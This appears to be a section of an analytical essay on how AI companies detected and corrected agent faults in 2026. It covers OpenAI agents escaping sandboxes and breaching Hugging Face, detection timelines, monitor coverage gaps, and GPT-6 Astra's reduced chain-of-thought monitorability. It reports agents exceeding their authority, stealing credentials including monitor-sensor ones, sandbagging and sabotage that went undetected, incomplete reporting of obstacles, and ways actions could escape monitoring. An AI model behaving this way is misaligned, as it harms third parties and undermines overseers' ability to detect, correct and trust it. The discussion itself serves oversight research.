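AI companies also have to detect and correct faults, and in 2026 several had to explain in public how well they had done it. In most of these cases, people and firms controlled AI from outside with the help of monitoring software. The published accounts describe agents that misbehaved during tests and tasks, not agents that rewrote themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about the claim on internal controllers. They do show how long detection took, what the monitors missed and whether faults came back after repairs, in systems far more capable than most of those in the experiments.

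### How much of the loop runs through AI

Control from outside a system becomes harder to distinguish from control within it as AI takes over building and checking AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In January, Fortune (2026) had reported that the share was 70% to 90% across the company and about 90% for the coding agent Claude Code, which therefore writes most of its own code. This is self-modification only in a loose sense, because engineers still direct and review the changes.

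Claude also does some of the research. In April, Claude-powered agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic writes that Claude is still much weaker at choosing goals, and that no AI can yet develop its own successor without people.

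OpenAI makes a comparable claim about GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog review of the company's safety report, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that this is its first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The tests included diagnosing failed research experiments and shortening the time needed to train a small language model.

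The companies report all of these figures about themselves, and at Anthropic an AI does some of the measuring. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, but a Claude judge decided which sessions had succeeded. If the judge misunderstands a task in the same way as the coder, it will overrate the work. Anthropic also warns that the eightfold rise since 2024 in the code its engineers merge almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

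An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. The checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third would be an improvement. The analysis can't measure how well the reviewer would catch new kinds of bug that Claude introduces. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. An engineer who needed one hour a day to review the code merged in 2024 would now need eight at the same reading speed.

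### How long detection took

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on their ability to exploit software flaws escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below combine several accounts. CyberScoop reports when the tests resumed, Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces the attack, and Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* covers how OpenAI worked out what had happened. OpenAI (2026) published its disclosure on 21 July.

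| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its evaluations after an interruption |
| 9 July | The agents take the first action that investigators later recovered |
| 11 July | The agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and OpenAI contacts it, unaware that its own agents were responsible |
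| 19 July | OpenAI identifies a breach of its own systems and starts revoking credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI learns that the two breaches are the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI took eleven days from the first recovered action to learn what its agents had done, and by then the attack had been over for a week. It found out almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had stopped the attack about two days after the agents reached its production systems, although it did not run the agents and could not see their reasoning.

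The agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, roughly 3,500 a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI said the incident hadn't affected customer data or the availability of Hugging Face's service, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026).

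The delay was partly due to gaps in monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and hadn't applied it to every run in which a model used tools. In Chin and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had more intrinsic variety than effective variety. It has since set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

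A second escape tested the new arrangements on 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the complaint's allegation that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested the allegations. If they are true, detection had become far quicker, and most of the delay was now in the response. At the average pace of the July attack, two hours would allow about 300 actions, although that attack involved many agents. The September agent apparently did little damage in that time.

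Other cases came to light much more slowly. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one in which agents reposted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. In another, agents found access keys to Department of Education data but gathered only public information. The agencies reported no harm, so error control may have had little to respond to.

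### Models that are harder to monitor

OpenAI's monitors check both a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that this reasoning had become less useful for monitoring than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. The model's full safety report, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. According to the trade publication Forkast, the score for control over the chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

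These results mostly show what Astra can do when someone tells it to hide. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

That last figure is hard to interpret because the number of flags depends both on how often a model misbehaves and on how often the monitor detects it. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor detected 90% of cases, Sol would receive 90 flags. Astra could receive 45 flags by misbehaving 50 times under an equally good monitor, or by misbehaving 100 times under a monitor that detected only 45% of cases. A less revealing chain of thought needn't reduce detection this much if the monitor can also see the model's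 actions, and Astra did better on other tests of whether it stayed within its authority. Still, a fall in flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the chain of thought has also become less revealing.

The decline continued with the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by thezvi, the model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests and shows more signs of detecting when it is being evaluated. OpenAI also considers how a model might damage the research behind later safety decisions, for example by altering evaluation results or giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments. This interference could look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm. A model that did this would change the reference people use to judge its successors.

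OpenAI treats monitoring as one of several layers of protection. It calls alignment (training a model to behave as intended) the primary safeguard, and it also restricts what models can reach. In July, the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, which according to Axios included sensor credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. A breach of one layer can therefore put another at risk, although obtaining a credential is different from disabling a sensor.

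OpenAI's monitoring uses less computing power than Ellen's inequality of monitoring might suggest. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much as the activity it monitors. Detectors that need little computing power inspect every step of a model's output and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that need more. However, this system looks only for a few kinds of behaviour, such as data theft and unauthorised access, whereas Ellen's claim is about tracking every effect.

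### Pauses, repairs and new faults

After the July attack, OpenAI halted all work in its research clusters that let its most advanced models run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then resumed each kind of work under tighter isolation or kept it paused. On 18 August, it reported that it had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

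These repairs didn't prevent the escape of 20 September. The July agents had used a previously unknown weakness in approved software, whereas the September agent used a configuration error, so OpenAI had evidently closed one route and left another open. It paused training again, this time for 11 days. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company set teams of its own agents to attack its defences, and they found more unknown flaws, escaped from their test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI reported that it had fixed these flaws and had found no route its agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, though this doesn't rule out routes that take more effort.

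OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

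The company also withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, it said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced it nearly two months later, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Because the comparison is with GPT-6, it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 improved on the withheld model, but it does suggest that the problem with reporting remained.

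Stopping a training run or a release is a blunt response, but it works even when nobody has diagnosed the fault, as restoring a program from a backup does. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. Each pause gives the company time for repairs, but a company with rivals may become less willing to accept the delay.

### Incidents without a denominator

The number of reported incidents depends heavily on what counts as an incident. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that by 10 September, Anthropic had found four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission. The California complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security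 researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Most of these could be minor or turn out to be false alarms.

None of the reports gives the number of runs in which an incident could have occurred. Eighty incidents would be a rate of 0.08% if they came from 100,000 runs, but less than one in a million if they came from 100 million. Even a reliable rate per run wouldn't give the probability that a modification causes an unacceptable failure, since most runs don't change the model and most incidents don't cause such a failure.

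Counts of faults omit those that nobody has detected. Some clearly went undetected in the past, because OpenAI has been reviewing its models' earlier activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Two separate reviews of the same records could give a rough estimate of how many faults remain undetected. If one review found 80 faults, another found 40, and 20 were on both lists, the second review would have found a quarter of the first one's faults. Presumably it would also have found about a quarter of all faults, so there would be about 160 in total, with 60 on neither list. The estimate would be too low if both reviews tended to notice the same conspicuous faults.

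Outside reviewers have so far had limited access. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse only the part of the July incident that took place from 7 to 13 July. A later pilot programme gives four research groups access to OpenAI's internal systems. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that one of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

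Successful corrections are also undercounted, because a blocked action or a bug caught in review is rarely reported. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic mentioned the fixes as an example of productivity, and they would probably have gone unreported otherwise.

Proponents of the impossibility argument can fairly point out that a company with large resources and strong reasons to prevent another escape had one within about two months. They can also point out that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, even though it scored better on alignment. That result only partly fits the expectation of some of Petillo's critics that control will get easier as AI becomes more intelligent. But one company's experience over a few months can't show that this pattern is unavoidable, and this record contains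 no evidence that uncorrected faults grow faster than later corrections can shrink them.

Critics can reply that several of the failures had ordinary causes that better practice could remove. OpenAI hadn't monitored every run, and the model mainly responsible for the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and ran with reduced safeguards. In the reported cases people also regained control, and the known damage was mostly to data and credentials. But they regained control from outside, by revoking access and stopping computers they owned, which wouldn't be possible with the self-sufficient machinery that Landry and Ellen have in mind.

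OpenAI came closest to testing internal control when it used its own agents to look for holes in its defences. The agents found flaws that people had missed, and people then decided what to repair and when to resume training. OpenAI expects models to take over most security work soon, including defence against other models. If models also approved the repairs, the results would be more direct evidence of what an internal controller can do.
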